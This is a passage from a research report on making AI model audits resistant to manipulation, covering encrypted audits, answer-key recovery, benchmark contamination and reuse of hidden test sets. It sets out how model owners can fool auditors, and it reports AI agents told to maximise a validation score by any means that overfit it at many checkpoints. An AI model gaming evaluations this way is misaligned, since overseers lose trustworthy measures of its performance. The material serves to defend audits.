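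The register would have to count every attempt by the same owner at the same claim, including attempts with supposedly new models. A commitment hides the model's weights, so the auditor can't tell whether a new commitment contains a retrained model or the old weights with a different random string. If the count were reset for each new model, owners could relabel the old one to get a fresh start. The register should also cover all the auditors that issue a given kind of certificate, because otherwise an owner that fails with one can go to another. Printing the number of attempts on the certificate would let customers judge for themselves.

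Such rules would still not catch an owner that makes further attempts through a subsidiary, and there is no evidence yet on how they would work in confidential audits. They would be a small burden on an honest owner, which can rehearse on its own data before it registers. If its true error rate is at most t, its chance of failing an attempt is at most about 1 in 1,500.

### Audits without a committed model

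Many audits have no commitment and no proof, so the auditor has to trust that customers get the same answers it does. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators usually have to announce such audits in advance, which gives the owner time to prepare answers meant only for the auditor. An auditor can compare the answers with what it thinks a plausible model would say, based for instance on a labelled dataset. But the paper proves that an owner who knows what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so the auditor has to keep its reference data secret.

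*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a fairness audit with 400 queries split equally between two groups, a model owner can hide 1 percentage point of excess unfairness by changing only two answers. The paper also cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, and deleted the advertisements those searches would bring up.

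Godinot and colleagues' remedy, R²esPIR (August 2026), hides from the owner which items count:

1. The auditor and the owner agree on a large candidate set C.
2. The owner runs its model on every item in C, stores the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a digest, a short value that fixes the table's contents.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random subset S and fetches the answers for S by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in a database without revealing which one.
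4. The auditor computes the approval gap on S and passes or fails the owner.

For each retrieval, the auditor sends an encrypted list of zeros with a single 1 at the position it wants. The owner, who cannot read the list, multiplies its table by it, and the auditor decrypts the result to get the answer. The auditor can also verify that the owner used the table the digest was computed from. This takes far less computation than running a whole model on encrypted inputs. With a table of 128 KiB, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each, the steps after setup took about a millisecond.

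The order resembles commit-sample-prove, except that the owner commits to its answers instead of its weights. Nothing in the protocol shows that a model produced those answers, let alone the model that customers use. To catch false ones, the auditor mixes in verification queries whose true answers it already knows, for instance because it has posed them through the public service. Suppose the owner falsifies m of the N answers, there are k verification queries, and each has a chance q of escaping the owner's notice. The chance of detecting the manipulation is then

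1 − (1 − q·m/N)^k.

Godinot and colleagues calculated this for an owner that wants to hide half of its true approval gap, in seven combinations of dataset and protected group. These are three of them, with 50 verification queries:

| Data and groups | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, R²esPIR | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
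| COMPAS criminal-justice records, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay social media posts, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection roughly doubles in the credit and HateDay cases, but much of the increase comes from the set-up. The owner doesn't know which items count, so it has to aim for a gap below the limit in case the auditor draws an unlucky sample. The theorem of Godinot and colleagues sets this safety margin at √(2 ln(4/β)/m_S), where β is the risk of failing that the owner accepts and m_S is the size of the smaller group in S. They used β = 20%. With the group sizes they report, the margin is larger than the permitted gap in all seven combinations, so the owner cannot reach its target. They counted the answers it would have to change to remove the gap completely. That takes twice the share of false answers that removing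 half the gap would, and detection depends on that share.

A bolder owner could accept roughly even odds of passing and bring the gap on C down only to the limit. This takes about the same share of false answers as in an ordinary audit and carries about the same risk of detection. The theorem by Godinot and colleagues gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with high probability. They describe it as a lower bound on the manipulation required, but fewer changes may be enough. R²esPIR does reliably prevent the easiest trick, which is to correct exactly the answers that the auditor will score.

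Godinot and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The owner knows C and can adjust the model's answers to everything in it. If C doesn't represent the people the system serves, a pass is weak evidence about how the system performs for them. The audit is still weak for small groups, as the HateDay figures show, and Godinot and colleagues suggest sampling each group separately. A stronger design would let the auditor run its own encrypted queries on a committed model, without a shared candidate set, but they think this still takes too much computation to be practical.

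R²esPIR also exposes more items than an ordinary audit does. By the end, the owner has seen every candidate in C, though it doesn't know which ones the auditor scored. If the auditor reuses C in the next audit cycle, the owner can train its next model on the entire set.

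## How often can the same audit items be used?

If the owner sees the items, the auditor can use them for only one round of audits. That round can cover many models and claims, as long as they are all final before the auditor draws the items. If the items stay hidden and only the results come out, as in an audit inside secure hardware, the auditor can reuse the same items in a series of audits. How many audits depends on how much each result reveals.

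### Items the owner has seen

Luck and colleagues regard their attacks as strong evidence against any design that reuses a test set after the owner has learned much of it. *AuditLock* gives a short proof that a larger set would not help. An analyst who has seen the sample, and may then choose any function to measure on it, can pick one that equals 0 on every sampled record and 1 on every other record. The function's average on the sample is 0, but its true average is 1 if no single record makes up a noticeable share of the population. The insurer with the lookup table exploits the same gap between the sample and the population.

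A set of audit items can stop being fresh even if nobody leaks an item. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes rules for AI agents that modify their own prompts, memory and tools, under which an audit sample is fresh for only one frozen candidate. If the developer uses the result to change the candidate, the changed version needs a new sample or a statistical method that accounts for the reuse. Lonkar also wants a log of which candidate the auditor tested on which items, and of any result that reached the system proposing the changes. A confidential auditor would need much the same log to know which of its items it can still use. Lonkar has tried the statistics only in a simulation, not on a working agent.

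Used items remain valid for testing the same committed model, so a second auditor can reuse them. The owner can also use them to prove a second claim about the model, but only if the scoring rule was fixed before the items were drawn. Otherwise, the owner could search the results for a statistic that happens to make the model look good.

Items that one company has seen are still fresh for another only if the first hasn't shared them, which the auditor can't check. An insurer might pass the test claims to a subsidiary, or to a contractor that trains models for several insurers. Two rivals tested on different sets even have a reason to swap them, since each would get the set it might face next. A cautious auditor would therefore treat an item as used for every company once any company has seen it.

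### One set for many models

This rule is less wasteful than it sounds, because the auditor can test many models on one set at the same time. Couteau and colleagues give the number of items needed. Let f₁, …, f_k be k yes-or-no scoring functions that the parties fix before the draw, for instance "the model gets this claim wrong". As before, g is the gap between a tolerable deviation from a claim and one the auditor should catch, while δ here is the acceptable chance of an unlucky sample. If the number of items m satisfies

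m ≥ 8 ln(2k/δ) / g²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, all k measured averages lie within g/4 of their true values. With g = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, each measured rate is within 1.25 percentage points of the truth, and the numbers are:

| Functions fixed before the draw | Items in one shared set | Items in k separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,955 | 16,955 |
| 10 | 24,323 | 243,230 |
| 100 | 31,692 | about 3.2 million |
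| 1,000 | 39,060 | about 39 million |

In the last column, the separate sets have the same joint guarantee. Sharing requires few extra items because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of k. Claims about small groups still require larger sets, as in a single audit.

Couteau and colleagues apply the result to several rules for one model, such as its accuracy and its approval rates in different groups. The owner runs the model once on every item and keeps the outputs, and any number of auditors can then check claims against those outputs. The proof does not require the k functions to involve the same model, so the result also covers ten insurers with one model each. The auditor would announce a closing date, collect all the commitments, and draw the items only after the last commitment has arrived. An insurer that misses the date would need a new set of items.

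The logarithm is there because testing more models makes it more likely that one of them scores well by chance. A simulation in *AuditLock* used 1,000 items and a margin of error calculated for a single candidate. With one candidate, the margin held in 99.5% of runs. With ten independent candidates, it held for all of them in 92.6% of runs, with 100 in 49.4%, and with 1,000 in 0.1%. Similar models tend to score well by chance together, so the correction is larger than necessary for them.

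*AuditLock* extends the idea to follow-up plans. If the parties list M possible plans before the audit, such as which model to test next after each possible result, they can choose among them after seeing the data. This adds a factor of M inside the logarithm. Each plan must be concrete enough to enumerate and reproduce, so "we will retrain and try again" is too vague.

### What a released score gives away

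If the items stay hidden, for instance inside secure hardware, the owner submits a model and receives only a score. Each score still reveals some information about the items, so reusing them can reveal more.

Suppose the owner knows which claims are in the set but not the auditor's decisions on them. The owner submits a model that denies everything, then one that approves claim 17 and denies the rest. If the score rises, the auditor considers claim 17 valid. The owner can recover the whole answer key by repeating this for every claim.

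*AuditLock* describes a more efficient version. The analyst assigns each record a random sign, +1 or −1, and asks for the average of the labels after each is multiplied by its record's sign. This amounts to asking for the accuracy of a model that answers at random. Each reply is a linear equation in the unknown labels, so n replies are almost always enough to solve for n labels.

In experiments with 400 records, the standard least-squares method recovered 64% of the labels after 40 queries, 84% after 200, and all of them after 400. A better method, which uses the fact that each label has only two possible values, needed about 240 queries to recover them all. *AuditLock* therefore advises custodians to count queries and to treat a set as used up after it has given about half as many full-precision answers as it has records.

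Rounding the reported accuracy helps if the steps are coarse enough. For 400 records, steps of 0.75 points only delayed full recovery of the key to about 280 queries. Steps of 2.5 points prevented full recovery in at least 19 of 20 runs, even with 480 queries. But an owner can gain an advantage without the full key, so preventing full recovery is a weak standard of safety.

The owner can inflate its score without knowing which claims are in the set. It could submit 1,000 worthless models that each approve or deny a claim based on an arbitrary function of its text. Suppose the auditor reveals only whether each model scored above or below 50% on 1,000 hidden items. The owner reverses the answers of the models that scored below 50%, then combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Each model now agrees with the hidden answers about 1.3 percentage points more often than chance, and the vote adds up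 these small advantages. By a standard approximation, the combined model scores about 79% on the hidden set, though it is right only half the time on new claims.

### Ways to release less

Adaptive data analysis is the study of how far one can trust conclusions from a data set when earlier answers from the same data have influenced later questions. The usual formulas for sampling error assume no such influence.

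In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm that controls an analyst's access to a hidden test set, or holdout. For each question, the algorithm compares the holdout's answer with the answer from the analyst's training set. If the two are close, it returns the training set's answer, which reveals little about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout's answer with random noise added and counts that answer against the analyst's limit. The noise comes from differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single record can influence an output.

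Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder, published in the same year, for machine-learning competition leaderboards. It releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the previous best by a significant margin. Otherwise, it returns the previous best score. Submitting the 1,000 worthless models would mostly reveal that they had not improved on the leader.

Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved in 2014 that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method, including a gatekeeper, can accurately answer an unlimited series of adaptive questions from a fixed sample. The reconstruction attack in *AuditLock* is a special case of this kind of limit.

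*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) compared several of these defences in an experiment. The hidden set held 200 puzzles in which a model has to transform a grid of coloured cells. An attacker made a total of 8,000 queries, proposing changes to the model and seeing only the released scores. The overfitting gap is the attacker's apparent improvement on the hidden set minus the improvement on fresh puzzles, measured in units of a prediction loss capped at about 4.6. The attacker won if the gap exceeded 1.64, the theoretical limit for a set of this size. Each defence had 20 runs with different random seeds.

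| Release method | Average gap | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score on the same set every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Score on a fresh subsample for each query | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score only | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

Fresh subsamples cut the gap by more than half, but the remaining gap of 1.37 was still 84% of the losing threshold. An auditor who relied on those scores would have credited the attacker with substantial progress it had not made. The zeros for the other methods come from one attack on one cell of the grid, and an attacker who knew about the rounding or the Ladder might do better.

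Larger sets also helped. The attacker won every run with up to 800 items and none with 3,200 or more. In a separate trial of the attack at full scale, the gap stayed below the threshold. Mittal and Gupta prove that the number of queries does not matter if the set gives accurate scores for every model the attacker could reach. That condition fails for models that can memorise the set, as most modern neural networks can.

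### Pass or fail only

The simplest way for the auditor to limit the leak is to announce only whether each model passed. The guarantee then rests on a counting argument, which Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) set out in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* and credit to Dwork and colleagues.

If everything the owner knows apart from the audit results is fixed, including any random choices it will make, then its first model is fixed too. Its second model can depend on the hidden set only through the first result, so there are two possible second models, one for a pass and one for a fail. There are four possible third models, and 2^(t−1) possible models in round t. All of these models are determined, at least in principle, before the auditor draws the items, so the auditor can treat them as a single list fixed in advance. Even a very long list is manageable because the number of items needed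 grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

Suppose the auditor plans 50 rounds. It wants every measured error rate to lie within 2 points of the true rate, with a total failure probability of 0.001. Over 50 rounds there are just under 2^50 possible models, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

n = ln(2 · 2^50 / 0.001) / (2 · 0.02²) ≈ 52,800 items.

If the auditor used a new set in each round instead, it would have to cover only 50 models, and each set would need ln(2 · 50 / 0.001) / (2 · 0.02²) ≈ 14,400 items. But it would need 50 such sets. The total depends heavily on what the auditor reveals and on when it retires the set:

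| Arrangement for up to 50 rounds | Total items |
|---|---|
| New set in each round, which the owner sees | 720,000 |
| One hidden set, exact error count released each time | 845,000 |
| One hidden set, pass or fail released each time | 52,800 |
| The same, but the auditor retires the set after the sixth failure | 30,400 |
| The same, but the auditor retires the set after the first pass | 14,400 |

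If only a pass or fail result is released, each extra round adds only about 870 items to the hidden set. Releasing exact error counts eliminates this saving, at least by this method of counting, because each count can take hundreds of thousands of values.

The last row applies to retries. An owner that keeps failing learns only that it has failed again, so its attempts form a list of only 50 entries, fixed in advance. One set of 14,400 items can therefore be reused for all 50 attempts if the items stay hidden, whereas the auditor would need a new set for each attempt if they were visible.

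These savings depend on keeping the items hidden, so the owner must not learn about them from the running time, error messages or a leak. The auditor must also choose the retirement rule before it starts. If certificates are public, the auditor has to count the results of every company it tests on the set, because each company can learn from the others' results, so ten insurers with five audits each use up the same 50 rounds. A hidden set can also go out of date, because claims drawn several years ago may no longer resemble the ones the model now decides.

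### REUSE

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, turn this counting argument into a working method called REUSE. It is designed for AI agents that propose changes to themselves and use a benchmark to decide which to keep. In each round, the agent proposes K candidates. REUSE compares each with the current version on a fixed hidden set and gives the agent only the identity of the promoted candidate, if there is one.

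Sun and colleagues distinguish three causes of false promotions. The best of several candidates may owe its place to luck, many rounds of testing give many chances of error, and later candidates may adapt to the results of earlier ones. Only the third comes from reusing the data, and standard corrections for multiple tests do not cover it. REUSE handles all three by dividing a total error budget α among all the comparisons that could arise. In round t, after p promotions, each candidate gets

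δ(t, p) = α · w_t · v_p / [ C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1) ],

where w_t = 1/(t(t+1)) and v_p = 1/((p+1)(p+2)). C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions among the earlier rounds, so C(t−1, p) · K^p is the number of possible histories. The last factor of K covers the choice among the current candidates. Over all rounds and histories these shares add up to at most α, so nobody has to set a maximum number of rounds beforehand.

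The comparison uses only items on which the two versions differ. A candidate that is no better than the current version should win at most about half of these items. REUSE promotes the candidate only if the probability of such a version doing at least as well as observed is within the candidate's share of the budget.

REUSE compares two versions, but an auditor could use the same budget for pass-or-fail decisions that check one model against a limit. In the 50-round example, keeping the 2-point margin in the last round would take about 20,200 items if no model had passed before, 42,100 after five passes and 67,200 after 25. Splitting the budget evenly over all histories would take 52,800 items in every case. REUSE therefore needs fewer items than an even split when one outcome is rare, but more when passes and failures alternate.

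Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a classifier that predicts forest cover type. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to the classifier in each of 200 rounds, and they repeated the search 30 times. With 2,000 evaluation items, the plain rule of promoting the best-scoring candidate made about 390 promotions, 75 of them false when checked on 50,000 separate records. REUSE made about 96 promotions, none of them false. The final classifiers were almost equally good, with true gains of 7.02 points for REUSE and 7.04 for the plain rule.

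The experiment does not show that accounting for histories was necessary. A simpler rule that split the error budget evenly over all comparisons and ignored adaptation also made no false promotions. It was much more conservative, gaining 2.35 points, but with 10,000 items its gain rose to 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19. The language model was also being used to build a better classifier, not to exploit the hidden set. REUSE's guarantee covers a hostile proposer if it learns only the decisions.

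### Why public benchmarks have held up better

Two studies from 2019, by Benjamin Recht and colleagues and by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, found that reusing public benchmarks had done less damage than this theory's worst case would suggest. According to Bertran and colleagues' summary, improvements on the old benchmarks largely carried over to fresh test data. The theory seems to predict that these benchmarks should have become useless years ago, because researchers have long tuned their models against the same few test sets and seen exact scores throughout.

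Bertran and colleagues think the reason is that successful methods are simple to describe. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the method they end up with is a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size. A short description can contain little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

The experiments used AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude and covered eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. One agent searched for a good model using scores from a validation set. Another program condensed that agent's strategy into a short prompt, and a new agent that had never had access to the validation set tried to reproduce the result from it. Prompts of 32 tokens were largely enough. In one case, a language-model design with about 30 non-standard choices could be reproduced from a 16-token prompt but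 not from an 8-token one.

In a second experiment, the agent learned only whether each model had beaten its previous best. It did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. This is encouraging for pass-or-fail audits because it suggests that an honest developer loses little when an auditor withholds scores.

Bertran and colleagues got a different result when they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate held-out data. These agents came from the same family as the well-behaved ones but had different instructions and access.

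An owner that wants to pass an audit with a bad model resembles the second group. Researchers usually want a method that works elsewhere, so they would regard a gain that exists only on the test set as a failure. The owner in a confidential audit may need only that gain. In an ordinary zero-knowledge audit, the owner also has the test items and can choose a model complex enough to store an answer for every one. The record of public benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that an auditor can safely reuse a set. It also doesn't show whether a model meets an absolute limit, such as a 5% error rate, because a benchmark can rank models correctly and still overstate the accuracy of all of them.

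The compression test separated exploiting checkpoints from honest ones with 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity, because the cheating agents' extra gains disappeared when a new agent worked from the short prompt. But the program that writes the prompt has to read the full record of the search, and an owner with something to hide could withhold or forge that record.

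## Can newly collected items stay ahead of training?

Newly collected items can stay ahead of training if the auditor can show that the owner froze the model before the items were created. The auditor can't reuse a set of items once the owner has read it, and so needs a steady supply. People create new material every day when they file insurance claims and report software bugs, and several public benchmarks for language models draw on material of this kind. Their operators judge freshness by the dates that model owners announce, which is weaker evidence than an audit needs, and some find only a few dozen usable items a month.

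### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects and consists of a bug report and the code before the repair. The model proposes a change without seeing the tests. It succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. Many tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task. In August 2024 it published 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on this set became standard in announcements of new models.

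OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had instructed GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its tactics. Each of the three models could reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. This can happen without cheating, because the projects are public and many AI developers train on public code.

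The exposure seems to have raised scores too. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require an edit_only parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

Those tasks were nearly impossible because their tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers checking each. It found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. Most of the flaws were tests that required details or features missing from the description. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

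Scores have kept rising since. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an archived leaderboard from Vals AI, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026, or 15 failures in 500 tasks. If Vals AI used the tests that OpenAI audited, the model passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have remembered the repairs or guessed what the tests required, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict, and the score alone cannot show which.

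OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. A revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, appeared in October 2026 with countermeasures against the exploits its developers had observed.

### How refreshed benchmarks work

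A refreshed benchmark adds items on a schedule, so that some are always newer than the models it tests. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 18 tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and data analysis, based on recent competitions, news articles, research abstracts and film synopses. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, starting with the oldest and the easiest, so the whole set is replaced in roughly six months. White and colleagues delay publishing each new batch by a month, which keeps about a sixth of the current questions private.

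Some of the tasks combine new material with a certain answer, so nobody has to judge what is correct. In one, a program inserts spelling mistakes into a recent research abstract, and the model has to restore the original.

An auditor should still count only the newest batch. If an owner has trained its model on the public five-sixths of the questions and the model answers all of those correctly, the earlier formula for partial exposure shows that it could score 95% overall while answering only 70% of new questions correctly. The private sixth is also hidden only from the public, because testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to its owner's servers.

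LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps its old problems and labels each with the date of the programming contest it came from. Evaluators can then select problems from after a model's training cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data. White and colleagues cite two studies in which models did far worse on contest problems published after the models' cutoffs. On older problems, success was closely related to how often the problems appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But date labels help only while new problems keep arriving. The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists the sixth release as the latest public one on 10 July 2026, and that release has no fresh problems for a model whose cutoff falls after its newest contest.

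Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the collection of software repairs:

1. They downloaded about 450,000 proposed code changes linked to bug reports, from more than 30,000 Python-based projects.
2. They kept about 153,400 that resolved a single report, came with tests and altered no more than 15 files.
3. A language model wrote instructions for installing each project. These worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
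4. They ran the tests before and after the human repair, and kept a task only if the repair turned failures into passes and broke nothing else.

This left 21,336 tasks, about one for every 21 changes downloaded. Most are used for training, and 294 chosen by stricter criteria made up the first version of the benchmark. Harbor, a platform for running benchmarks, now lists 860 tasks in monthly batches. The leaderboard flags a model's result if any of the tasks are older than the model's release.

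Automation brings back some faults that human reviewers had removed. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to predict whether a bug report is clear enough to work from. On 413 test cases it was right 79% of the time, slightly below the 80% baseline of always giving the more common answer. When predicting whether the tests were fair, it beat the equivalent baseline by 67% to 56%.

### Why lower scores on new items can mislead

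Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. All seven did worse on the new tasks. These are five of them:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
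| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

Contamination is one explanation, but the new tasks may also be harder or less fair. Engineers had checked the old tasks by hand, while Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new ones may be impossible to solve from the description. Comparing the two DeepSeek versions is more informative because both were tested on the same tasks. The later version scored 4.5 points higher on the old benchmark but no higher on the new one. Exposure to the old tasks could explain this, but so could an improvement that suits the 12 projects in the old benchmark.

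Older models can help separate contamination from difficulty. Badertdinov and colleagues also compared tasks from January 2025 with those from March and April. Four of the models came out in 2024 and could not have trained on either group. They scored an average of 1.9 points higher on the later tasks, so those tasks were probably no harder. The nine entries for models released after 1 March averaged about the same score on both groups. Exposure to the January tasks could explain the difference of about two points between the older and newer models' changes in score, but so could chance.

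Much larger shifts have occurred that contamination does not explain. SWE-rebench (2026) reports that the model Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on tasks from January 2026 and 58.5% on those from February. Kimi K2 Thinking went from 43.8% to 57.4%, so the two models switched order. Between the two evaluations, the leaderboard's operators removed a limit of 80 steps per task and, for some tasks, began giving the models the names of functions that the tests call. If they had made the opposite changes, the same models would have appeared to do much worse on new items.

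Small batches make scores noisier. The February set had 57 tasks, so the standard error from the choice of tasks is about 6 points for a model that solves 65% of them. The leaderboard reports an error of 0.66 points for the top model, but this covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. The top 20 entries are within 7.3 points of one another.

Part of the drift in LiveBench scores comes from its update rule, which replaces the easiest sixth of the questions. If a model gets 90% of those questions right and 60% of their replacements, its total falls by 5 points, even if it has never seen any of the questions.

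### From a cutoff date to a timestamp

A cutoff date is the owner's own statement about its training. An insurer could report a cutoff of 30 June, continue training until September, and then be audited on claims from July and August. It would not necessarily be lying, because "cutoff" may refer only to the main training run, not later fine-tuning. Release dates are better evidence for a model with public weights, since anyone can keep a copy, but they are poor evidence for a model behind a web service, which the owner can update without changing its name.

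A commitment with a trusted timestamp removes the need for the owner's word:

1. The owner finishes training, computes the commitment com to its weights, and sends it to a timestamping service.
2. The service signs com together with the current time, T. The owner gives the auditor the signed record.
3. The auditor collects items that came into existence after T and draws its sample from them.
4. The owner proves its score on those items for the weights behind com.

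The signature shows that the commitment com existed by time T, and the binding property stops the owner from switching to other weights later. The weights therefore cannot depend on anything that first became known after T, and the auditor doesn't have to learn what the owner trained on or when training stopped. Delaying the timestamp only shortens the period from which the auditor can collect items. The owner could backdate it only with the timestamping service's help, so an auditor might ask for signatures from two services or an entry in a public log.

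An insurer could still cheat by timestamping 1,000 different models on the same day, since commitments take little effort to make. It could then wait for new claims to come in, see which model handles them best, and submit that one. The auditor therefore has to count every timestamped model as a separate attempt and enlarge the test to match, as it would for retries.

The items need reliable dates too, and these are harder to establish. A timestamp proves that a document existed by a certain time, but the auditor needs to know that it did not exist earlier. A claim for storm damage cannot be older than the storm. For most other claims, the auditor depends on whoever recorded the date. That should not be the insurer, which could present old claims as new, so the auditor could get the records from hospitals or repair shops instead.

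Even a correctly dated new item can be based on old material, one of the five routes of contamination described earlier. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, use language models to write new questions from textbooks published between 2012 and 2022 or 2023. They leave out the end-of-chapter exercises to avoid copying existing problems, but a model may still have trained on the chapters.

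A timestamp also doesn't prevent an agent with tools from looking up the answer during the test. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench tasks without network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human-written fix. SWE-rebench's operators turned off web search for two coding agents and checked a third by hand because it had no setting to turn search off.

### How long the auditor has to wait

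The auditor can't start collecting until T, so the wait depends on how quickly usable items arrive. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, an update covering March, April and part of May 2026 added 110 tasks, or roughly 44 a month. At that rate, collecting 1,000 items would take almost two years, and 10,000 would take about 19 years. SWE-bench-Live (2025), a similar project, grew faster, from 1,319 tasks to 1,565 between May and June 2025. But *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) points out that the pace of software development, the availability of projects and the cost of checking tasks limit all such collections.

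An insurer that decides 50,000 claims a month would supply 10,000 in about six days. But a small group that files 1% of those claims would take 21 months to supply the 10,400 items that the earlier fairness example required from it. If the owner retrains in the meantime, the auditor has to begin again with a new T, so an owner that updates its model every month could never complete such an audit.

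If the auditor has older items that the owner has never seen, it can avoid the wait by drawing from them as soon as it receives the commitment.

### Customers' queries as audit items

A deployed model constantly receives new queries. OATH, the system by Franzese and colleagues, checks fairness on these queries, so the auditor needs no data of its own and doesn't have to guess what a realistic input looks like. The auditor could also record when each customer's commitment to a query arrives.

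What the queries lack is a right answer. Of the four measures of fairness that Franzese and colleagues cover, only demographic parity can do without one:

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Needs the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all people approved | No |
| Equality of opportunity | Share approved among those who deserve approval | Yes |
| Predictive equality | Share approved among those who do not | Yes |
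| Equalized odds | Both of the last two | Yes |

In addition to trustworthy queries that have no labels, OATH tests the model on a labelled calibration set. The auditor cannot fully trust this set because it belongs to the owner, who could forge an easy one.

Waiting for outcomes only partly helps, because the model's decision affects which outcomes become known. Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 claims and wrongly denies 1,000. If one in ten of those customers appeals and wins, the records show 100 errors. The error rate appears to be 1% instead of 10%, so the insurer passes an audit with a 5% limit. A lender has a worse version of this problem, since nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

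The auditor could instead pick a random sample of queries, regardless of what the model decided, and pay independent assessors to judge them. OATH is designed to hide customers' data from the auditor, but the assessors would have to read the claims, so the sampled customers would probably have to consent. If those who refuse differ from those who agree, the sample is no longer random.

Some queries in each new batch may closely resemble earlier ones. A customer with a chronic illness may file almost the same claim every month, and an owner that has trained on the January claim has in effect seen the February one. The auditor can reduce this overlap by excluding customers who were in earlier batches, but the audit then covers only new customers.

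## How can items be generated from a committed program and a secret seed?

An auditor can turn one short random value, the seed, into as many audit items as it needs. If the auditor commits to the seed before the owner commits to its model, the owner can't know the items in advance, and anyone can later check that the auditor didn't pick them by hand. The auditor also doesn't have to wait for new claims or bug reports. The main drawback is that the certificate covers generated items, which may differ from the cases the model will decide.

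### From a seed to an item

The auditor needs two programs. A pseudorandom function F takes the seed s and an item number i, and returns bits that nobody without s can feasibly tell from coin tosses. A generator G turns those bits into a test input x and its right answer y:

u_i = F(s, i)

(x_i, y_i) = G(u_i)

For F, the auditor can use HMAC-SHA256, a standard hash function that takes a secret key, with the seed as the key. The same seed and number always give the same item, so the auditor can store a 32-byte seed instead of 10,000 items. Election auditors choose ballots in much the same way. Ronald Rivest's *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) describes a method in which they roll 24 ten-sided dice to get a seed. For each random number they need, they then append a counter to the seed and hash the result.

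A generator for the insurer's audit might draw a policy, a treatment, a date and a cost, work out the right decision from the policy's rules, and write everything up as a claim. This works only where a program can compute the right answer, which rules out claims that depend on a doctor's judgement.

Some benchmarks already generate items from seeds. *CrackMeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reverse-engineer small programs, and uses seeds to set the passwords and constants inside them. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers 41 families of electrical engineering problems. Its generator takes a public problem and redraws values such as network parameters or the location of a fault. It keeps the new problem only if a reference program can solve it, the scoring program accepts the solution, and no small change to that solution scores higher. If a draw fails, the generator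 redraws by a fixed rule, so anyone with the seed would discard the same draws. If an auditor discarded items by hand instead, it could quietly drop the ones a favoured owner's model gets wrong.

A mistake in a generator can affect thousands of items. Trashchenkov recommends investigating any problem that every tested agent fails, and found a bug in a scoring program this way that automatic consistency checks had missed.

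### Committing to the seed
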